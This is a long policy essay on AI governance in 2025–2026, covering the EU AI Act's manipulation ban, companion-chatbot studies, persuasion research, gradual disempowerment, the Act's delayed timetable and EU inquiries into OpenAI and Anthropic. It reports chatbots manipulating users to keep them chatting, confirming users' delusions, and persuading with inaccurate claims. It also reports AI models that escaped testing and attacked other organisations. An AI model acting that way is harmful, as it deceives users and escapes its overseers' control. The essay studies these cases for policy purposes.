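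Faster discussion would have made little difference to Taiwan's timetable. The discussion took an afternoon, but the legislature did not pass the act until July, and the 24-hour rule took effect more than eight months after the assembly. AI could help more by making it cheaper to hold assemblies often, or in several languages at once.

### Who has to answer an assembly on AI?

The largest recent exercise, the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, used AI to facilitate and translate the discussions. Governments have drawn on the findings in advisory reports and plans for buying AI, but none had to reply to them. The project concedes that "usable leverage remains limited" in the oversight of AI. In a forum also held in 2025, Stanford's laboratory asked roughly 500 people in the United States and India what AI agents should be allowed to do. Companies such as Meta and PayPal took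 part voluntarily and could ignore the results.

The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes connecting such exercises to people with power. International bodies would create "docking points", set occasions on which they hear and consider the results of public deliberations. The paper suggests starting with the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Officials could still choose not to act on what they heard.

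Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent system of citizens' assemblies since 2019, and its parliament must debate their recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. A similar rule in Taiwan would have required the ministry to publish which of the groups' ideas it had put into the fraud bill and which it had dropped, so people would not have to rely on Tang's recollection.

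## The EU ban on manipulative AI and the protection of autonomy

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people into seriously harmful decisions of any kind. This makes it broader than Taiwan's fraud act, which targets advertisements that trick people out of their money. The ban protects autonomy as freedom from manipulation, but not as real power over one's life. It has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No regulator is known to have fined anyone under it.

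### The four conditions

In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the ban. They do not bind courts, but national regulators will probably follow them. Under the guidelines, a practice is illegal only if it meets four conditions:

1. **Supply or use.** Someone puts an AI system on the market or uses it.
2. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously notice, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
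3. **Distorted behaviour.** The technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, and the person decides something they otherwise would not have.
4. **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique through the changed behaviour to the harm.

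The word "purposefully" is misleading, because the ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation. A chatbot can learn to manipulate from its training data, or because people gave manipulative answers higher ratings. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban also covers some techniques that people notice but cannot resist. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the company took suitable precautions. Ordinary persuasion is also lawful, so an app may give its users honest reasons to exercise more. The Commission wants regulators to read the ban narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines.

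### A chatbot that resists a goodbye

Companion chatbots act as a friend, partner or therapist. Most of the companies that make them earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they profit when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when someone tries to leave. They had the language model GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app.

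On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to farewells were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, so companies can evidently build a companion without them. The audit involved no real users, so it did not measure how often they receive such replies. In three separate sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. If users of the five apps say goodbye about as often, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a farewell.

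The researchers then tested whether the replies keep people chatting. They asked 1,161 adults to talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot built for the experiment and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random, and could leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
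| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Describes grabbing the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

If a regulator brought a case against a companion app that often begs users to stay, the first condition would be easy to meet because the app is on the market. The second would be fairly easy too, because the plea comes just after the user has decided to leave and takes advantage of the politeness people show even to machines. The company could call the behaviour incidental, but that would not be very convincing if a third of the app's replies to farewells were like this.

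The third condition is harder to meet. Random assignment gives good evidence that the replies changed what people did, and people stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. But the Commission requires a substantial effect on behaviour, and most people stayed only a minute or so longer. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, so these people still knew what they wanted. A regulator would have a much stronger case on behalf of someone who tries to log off every night and regularly stays for another hour.

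### Why harm is the hardest condition to prove

The most effective reply in the experiment kept people 82 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did. Someone who received it once a day would lose about eight hours a year, which few regulators would call significant harm. Under the guidelines, short and reversible effects may fall below that threshold unless they occur often.

The Commission uses a hypothetical companion app to illustrate psychological harm. The app makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicidal behaviour or violence. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that psychological harm is difficult to measure because it can build up slowly and go unnoticed. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure such harm and left it to future research.

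Even if a regulator found users in serious distress, it would have to link this distress to the farewells. Lonely people are more likely to use a companion heavily, so comparing heavy users with everyone else would not show whether the app had harmed them. A long experiment would be much better evidence. A company could give half its users neutral goodbyes for six months and compare the two groups' sleep, spending and messages about self-harm. Companies routinely test designs on their users this way, and a regulator could demand the results.

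The ban applies when harm is reasonably likely, so a regulator does not have to wait until somebody is hurt. The threshold is also lower for children and other vulnerable people. A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers AI that exploits vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of an AI toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges. Loneliness is not a listed vulnerability, and this ban also requires significant harm.

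Anyone can complain to a regulator about a suspected breach, but users might not complain about the tactics that work best. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a farewell and one of the replies. People who saw the hint about one more thing recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but they were no more inclined to quit the app, warn others or say the company deserved to be sued. The clingy and coercive replies made people far angrier but held their attention for less time.

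Other European laws can be enforced without proof of harm. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025, mainly because it lacked a proper legal basis for using personal data and had no adequate age checks. EU consumer law forbids unfair practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so a regulator could use that rule against manipulative farewells without showing that anybody became ill.

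### Political persuasion by chatbots

Political persuasion is a harder test of the second condition, because a chatbot can change someone's mind with arguments alone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on the subject. The researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults and had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and were compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

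A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by almost 12 points. An earlier version was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of its effect remained a month later. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

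Many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring messages to each person, and the Commission uses personalised manipulation as an example of a forbidden technique. In these experiments, giving the model information about the participant increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence had a much larger effect, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. People changed their minds more when the model made more checkable claims.

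The most persuasive systems were also less accurate. About 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16% on average. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found no good evidence that the false claims were what persuaded people. When they told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. A company accused of breaking the ban on deceptive techniques could therefore argue that the number of claims had changed people's minds, and that accurate ones would have worked equally well. A regulator would also struggle to show that voting for a different party counts as significant harm.

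Participants were paid, whereas a real campaign has to find people willing to argue with a chatbot. If a campaign reaches 2% of voters and moves each by 10 points, average voter opinion shifts by only 0.2 points, and by less than 0.1 points a month later. That could still decide a very close referendum. The technology has improved since these experiments. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI now beats expert human persuaders in written conversations.

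### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments show what a chatbot can do to people but not how often it happens. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied how often by examining 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

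The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not truly their own, or acts against their own values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had a Claude model rate this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

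Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them. In a typical case, a user suspected a conspiracy against them and Claude confirmed it with phrases such as "100% certain". Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

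The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted in a way that seemed to conflict with their values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

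These numbers are rough. The researchers checked the grader against human judgements, and it came within one level on the four-level scale more than 95% of the time, but that is a generous standard for separating severe cases from moderate ones. Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to small errors. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the cases it marked severe would be mistakes. But the study probably also missed many real harms, because people who regret following advice often don't return to tell the chatbot. It covered only Claude and looked at each conversation separately, so it could not follow anyone over time.

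In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Training a chatbot to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models and found that it did not strongly encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

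The ban covers only part of this. A chatbot that confirms a delusion and so leads someone to do something dangerous might meet all four conditions. But many users asked Claude what to say to a partner, copied the answer and came back for the next one. Claude did not trick them, and a regulator could hardly call answering a request a manipulative technique.

### Companion laws and lawsuits elsewhere

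California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on warnings. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal messages. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier version of the bill also restricted features that encourage heavier use, but legislators removed those restrictions, so a chatbot may still plead with an adult not to leave if the adult knows it is AI.

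China's rules on human-like AI services deal with farewells much more directly. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 required companion services to provide an easy exit and to stop promptly when a user asks to leave. It banned "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The final rules appear to have taken effect in July 2026. The exit requirement is far easier to enforce than the European ban, because a regulator can check whether a chatbot stops when asked and doesn't have to measure anyone's mental health. But the draft also required training data to reflect "core socialist values", so it would protect users from manipulation by companies while giving the state more influence over what chatbots tell them.

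In the United States, Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. The cases are at an early stage.

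False advertising is easier to prove than manipulation, because the states can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew. They may not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The lawsuits could also reveal internal data on distressed users, which European regulators would need for a case under Article 5. But a company can respond to a false advertising claim by advertising more carefully, without changing the chatbot.

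### Losing influence without manipulation

All these measures assume that a company or its chatbot does something wrong to a user. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their future even if every chatbot were honest. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Firms and states serve people partly because they depend on human labour and cooperation.
2. AI becomes a cheaper substitute for that labour. The change speeds up once people expect it, since few will spend years training for a job that AI may soon do.
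3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages. They also use AI in administration, policing and the army, so fewer officials and soldiers are in a position to refuse an order.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend the others. If state payments replace wages, for example, citizens depend on the government just as the government stops depending on them.
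5. People end up with little say over what happens. They may still live comfortably, or they may be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI businesses outbid them.

Kulveit and colleagues support the third step with the example of "rentier states", countries that live largely on income from oil or other resources. Rulers who do not need to tax their citizens tend to give them less say in government. Norway is an important exception, since it has enormous oil revenues and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive an influx of resource income if they exist beforehand.

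Sharma and colleagues suggest the process could begin before AI replaces anyone. People who work with AI may outcompete those who don't. If they also let AI make their moral judgements, more and more of the economy's output will reflect values nobody deliberately chose.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and imagine a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise against AI, and governments and companies to respond. They may act well before the technology arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can start a run on it.

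This is a strong objection to treating the outcome as the natural result of current trends, but it is weaker as reassurance. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect companies to overcome it with their growing wealth. Jedlička himself expects conflict and sudden reversals, which could leave people with either more influence or less.

Pensioners are another counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet governments take great care not to offend them because they vote in large numbers. This suggests that a vote can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and a government that tried to cancel elections would still need soldiers and officials to cooperate. Nobody has yet seen how well voting rights hold up when a government doesn't need that cooperation.

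People could also keep their economic power by owning a share of AI companies, either directly or through a public fund. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence on the government. Alaskans could still vote the governor out, and he did not win a second term.

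### Why banning techniques does not help

Suppose an insurance company replaces 500 claims handlers with an AI system. The company tells everyone exactly what it is doing, the system makes fewer mistakes, and customers pay less. The former employees find lower-paid work and pay less tax, so their town comes to rely on the insurer's taxes. Ten years later, the town council listens to the insurer far more than to the former employees.

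Article 5(1)(a) does not apply to any of this, because the company used AI but no subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. Customers made an informed choice to save money, and so did the managers. The former employees lost influence because thousands of firms made similar choices, so a regulator could not trace the loss to one company's conduct, and a stricter ban on manipulation would not change the result.

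Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer because it concerns who makes decisions. It requires companies to design "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, lending and policing, so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, override its output and stop it. Lawmakers have postponed this duty until December 2027 for most high-risk systems, a category that generally does not include companion chatbots.

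Human oversight can also become a formality. If a bank employee has to review 400 automated loan decisions in an eight-hour day, each one gets 72 seconds, and the employee will probably approve nearly all of them. To spend ten minutes on each, the bank would need about eight times as many reviewers. Article 14 gives the bank's own staff the power to intervene, so it does little to give applicants influence over the bank.

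Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures, including laws that reserve critical decisions for people, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human work. They also suggest tracking the problem, for example by measuring AI's share of economic output and of major company decisions. They regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because each one gives up some of the wealth that AI could create. A country that adopted such limits on its own would risk falling behind others, so the limits would work much better under an international agreement.

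## The EU AI Act's timetable, 2021 to 2027

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act's requirements for most high-risk AI systems, including human oversight of hiring and lending software, will apply from December 2027, more than six and a half years later. Other parts took effect sooner. In October 2026 the Commission announced its first use of new powers over AI developers, and it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that hacked other organisations.

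### From proposal to law

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses, set strict duties for high-risk ones such as marking exams and scoring borrowers, and left most others alone. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, the Act's term for foundation models. These models fit badly into the scheme because they have no single use.

OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, while the Commission's proposal was still before the European Parliament and national governments. Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for developers of models like the one behind ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties in November, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral, and suggested codes of conduct instead. Negotiators settled the dispute that December, after three days of talks. They agreed that all developers of general-purpose models would have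 to document them and respect copyright law. Developers of the most capable models would also have to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure.

The late addition made the negotiations harder, but without it the Commission would have had no case to examine against OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a chronology that its research service keeps up to date, gives the stages that followed:

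- **1 August 2024.** The Act entered into force, with almost all its duties still to come.
- **2 February 2025.** The first eight bans applied, including the one on manipulation.
- **2 August 2025.** The duties for developers of general-purpose models applied, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them.
- **2 August 2026.** The Commission gained that power. The high-risk duties were originally due on the same day.
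- **2 December 2027.** Duties will apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, lending and policing.
- **2 August 2028.** Duties will apply to high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. This is a year later than first planned.

### Why the high-risk duties are late

The Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, but it does not specify how many good candidates a hiring program may wrongly reject. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details, and the law presumes that a company following them complies. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. Negotiators did not agree on the Act until seven months later, so the committees began work while its requirements could still change. The committees also need consensus among experts from many countries and companies,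 in a field with few settled methods.

They missed the April deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still under development.

Many EU countries also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had only a little over 125 staff in 2025, and some of them worked on research funding and support for companies.

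Meanwhile, in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled it out that week, but in November the Commission proposed a delay. *Why the EU rewrote its landmark AI law* (Schaefer, 2026) describes a growing debate in Brussels over whether regulation slows innovation, and reports the reply from critics of the changes that the EU had barely implemented the law.

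It is hard to separate the effect of the lobbying from that of the missing standards, which gave the companies a good argument for delay. The Commission's first plan would have applied the duties soon after standards or similar guidance became available, and by December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the governments preferred a fixed date. A fixed date is easier to plan around, but companies now have until December 2027 even if the standards are ready sooner.

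Changing the timetable took a further eight months. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update*, and the EU published the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, on 24 July. It took effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline. Until the spring, companies did not know whether the deadline would move, so they risked wasting money if they paid to comply on time and breaking the law if they waited.

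The same negotiations showed that the EU can move faster. In January 2026 there was an international outcry after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real women and children. Lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent or generate depictions of child abuse. It applied from 2 December, about eleven months after the scandal. The ban needed no technical standard, and a bill to amend the Act was already in progress.

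### AI progress over the same period

The table uses METR's time horizon estimates to roughly compare the law's pace with the technology's. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete, here with a 50% success rate.

| Date | Stage of the Act | Time horizon of a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Proposal | About 10 seconds (GPT-3) |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | About 5 minutes (GPT-4) |
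| February 2025 | First bans | About 40 minutes (o1) |
| August 2025 | Duties for model developers | About 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) |
| November 2026 | Three months after enforcement began | About 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

The last figure comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher had guessed early in the year that the best model would reach a task length of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours as a high estimate.

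The recent figures are the least certain. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. In January, people had completed only five of METR's 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the other times were estimates, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it revised its method.

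ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested the effect of errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is better established than the length of the horizons.

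Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model that could do the shorter ones could soon do the longer ones, so part of the rise between the Act's political agreement and the first bans was easier than it looks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, so this objection applies less to the growth since then.

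### Four doublings in sixteen months

Newsroom America's summary of METR's results gives a doubling time of four months. The delay from August 2026 to December 2027 lasts 16 months, which allows 16 ÷ 4 = 4 doublings, and 2⁴ = 16. If the trend continues, AI will be able to complete tasks 16 times as long by the time the duties apply. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 16 months | Growth in time horizon |
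|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (latest reported rate) | 4.4 | 22-fold |
| 4 months | 4 | 16-fold |
| 6.5 months (METR's trend since 2019) | 2.5 | 5.5-fold |

At the middle rate, a horizon of one work week in November 2026 would become eight or nine weeks by December 2027.

A 16-fold rise in this number does not mean a 16-fold rise in AI's effect on society. A model with a 40-hour horizon fails about half the time on tasks of that length. If a project consists of five such tasks, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the model completes the whole project about 3% of the time. Someone also has to check its work, and checking a week of programming can take days.

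METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. Employees have to deal with colleagues, unclear aims and things that nobody has written down. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies measured different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the estimates between June and October, so the calculation above probably overstates progress in everyday research work.

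Many of the systems covered by the delayed duties can do harm without a long time horizon. Ranking a job application takes a computer less than a second. Suppose hiring software handles 10 million applications a year and unfairly rejects 1% of them. Over 16 months, it would unfairly reject about 133,000, even if AI made no progress. The harm from postponing these duties depends more on how many employers and banks use AI than on the trend in METR's graph. The time horizon matters more for the duties on developers of the most capable models, which the EU did not postpone.

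### What the EU has opened against OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

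On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Some headlines treated these as already under way, such as Securities Times' *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* ("Two American AI companies face formal EU investigation"). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had therefore opened no formal proceedings and accused neither company of breaking the law. It could open proceedings in December or January.

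A company can still be fined solely for giving a false or incomplete answer to a request. The maximum fine for breaking the main duties is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to fix a model or withdraw it from the European market.

The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers told Euronews in October that the exemption could cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's introductory text supports this reading, since it calls for developers of the riskiest models to manage risk throughout a model's life. But a court may give more weight to the exemption because it is in the binding part of the law.

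If the exemption applies, the Commission has strong powers, but they begin too late in a model's development. A company could run a dangerous model internally for months, and the duties would apply only once it put the model on the market. If the Commission's reading prevails, the Act would cover the stage at which these two incidents occurred. The Commission asked its questions about ten weeks after it gained the power to do so, which is quick compared with the rest of the timetable.

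### Codes of practice

The Commission has not yet asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models. It relies instead on a code of practice, a document that developers can sign to show how they intend to meet their duties. Independent experts began drafting it in September 2024, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, and published the final version in July 2025. They missed their deadline by about ten weeks but finished in less than ten months, while the standards bodies needed more than three years to produce their first AI standard.

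The experts could work faster because they wrote the text themselves and did not need national bodies to approve it. They were also writing for a few dozen developers, while the high-risk standards have to suit companies making products as different as exam software and surgical robots.

In exchange, the code has less legal force. According to the European Parliament's chronology, following a standard brings a presumption that a company complies, but following the code does not. Signing is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and Meta did not. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. For those that signed, officials can check specific commitments. The Commission can compare the security measures that OpenAI and Anthropic promised with what they had in place when their models escaped.

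### Utah's prescribing pilot

A regulator can also let a company start under close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
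2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. Utah could set this up quickly because a 2024 state law lets officials relax particular rules for a company during a trial. Another company's AI was already renewing prescriptions there for nearly 200 common medicines.

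Unlike the EU's dates, Utah's stages depend on use. Physicians continue to check everything if few patients sign up, while the state learns quickly if thousands do. But small numbers of patients reveal only common problems. If the first 100 patients suffer no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no case in 100 patients (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 patients without serious harm, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne cream, which rarely causes serious harm, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill. A patient count also doesn't measure quality, so Utah should keep the strict checks if physicians are correcting many prescriptions.

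The approach suits decisions that a physician can review one at a time. It would work less well for a new general-purpose model, which millions of people may use in its first week, or for an AI agent whose first serious mistake is breaking into another company.

### Is the delay useful?

According to the amendment text that the Council of the EU published in May 2026, applying the law in stages means that experience with the parts already in force can improve how officials apply the rest. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report criticised Europe's burden of regulation, made a stronger version of this argument in September 2025. He wanted to pause the high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks.

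There are good practical reasons for the delay. If a small company builds a hiring tool around its own reading of the Act and the standards then require something else, it has to pay for the work twice. A large competitor can more easily afford that, so enforcing unclear rules could leave the market to a few big firms. The delay also gives officials a chance to correct mistakes. The EU amended the Act within two years of its entry into force, although CFG had expected this to be difficult.

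In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) replies that the EU wasted this chance. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because companies will face much the same burden in December 2027 as they would have in August 2026.

People who want stricter rules can object that officials learn little from duties that nobody has to follow. Regulators will find out which hiring tools discriminate and which safeguards work mainly from the records and incident reports that the Act requires. No fines are known so far, so even the bans have taught regulators little about enforcement.

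The amendment also delayed one of the EU's best opportunities to learn, the regulatory sandboxes where companies can test AI under official supervision, somewhat as Nolla Health does in Utah. The original Act required every member country to have one by August 2026. The deadline is now August 2027, only four months before most of the high-risk duties apply. A narrower amendment could have kept the sandboxes on schedule and postponed only the duties that depend on missing standards.

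## Two plans from 2026: build institutions quickly or slow AI down

When laws arrive years after the technology they govern, as much of the EU's AI Act will, governments can try to act faster or to slow the technology down. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed the first approach, listing new taxes, funds and safety bodies to set up while AI keeps advancing. In July the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, proposed that the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. By early December neither country had adopted either plan, though they had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

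### OpenAI's list of ideas

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) is a 13-page paper whose 20 ideas OpenAI describes as "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI asked for comments, received more than 400 responses by June, and offered grants of up to $100,000 to people who develop the ideas further. The table covers six of the ideas and follows OpenAI's own summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*.

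| Idea | Who would act | What the summary leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Government, with help from AI companies | Its size, who pays into it and who runs it |
| Taxes on capital and AI profits | Legislators | Which taxes, at what rates and from when |
| "Right to AI" | Governments and companies, by making access cheap and offering training | How much access counts as enough, and who pays |
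| Audits of the most capable models | Officials who set standards, and a network of auditors | Which models qualify, and what follows a failed audit |
| Incident reporting | Companies, by telling the authorities about failures, misuse and near misses | Deadlines and penalties |
| Public input on AI design | Nobody in particular | Who organises it, and whether a company must follow the result |

The tax idea responds to a real problem with how the US funds state pensions and health care for the elderly, which depend partly on payroll taxes. An employer and a worker on $60,000 a year pay $9,180 between them, and that money disappears if software replaces the worker. The employer pays 21% corporation tax on its extra profit, so the government as a whole may lose fairly little, but none of that tax reaches the pension system unless Congress redirects it. OpenAI suggests several remedies without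 choosing between them, including higher taxes on capital gains, on company profits or on "automated labor", with incentives for firms that retain and retrain staff. A tax on automated labour would be especially hard to write, since officials would have to decide whether software replaces a person or merely helps one.

OpenAI would gain directly from a right to AI, because a government that pays for people's access becomes a customer. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, points out that OpenAI's paper moves from schools and libraries without AI to a request that governments build power supplies for AI faster. He also objects that OpenAI could start giving the public a say in its models without waiting for governments. The company has consulted people about its models' behaviour, but it kept the final decision each time.

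### Who would pay into the fund?

The public wealth fund is the most ambitious of the 20 ideas. It would invest in AI companies and the businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* supports the fund, arguing that wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots", so more people need to own some.

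Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* summarises press reports from July that Sam Altman had discussed giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake was worth about $42.6 billion, or $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If a fund held the stake and paid out 5% of its value every year, each person would receive about $6 a year.

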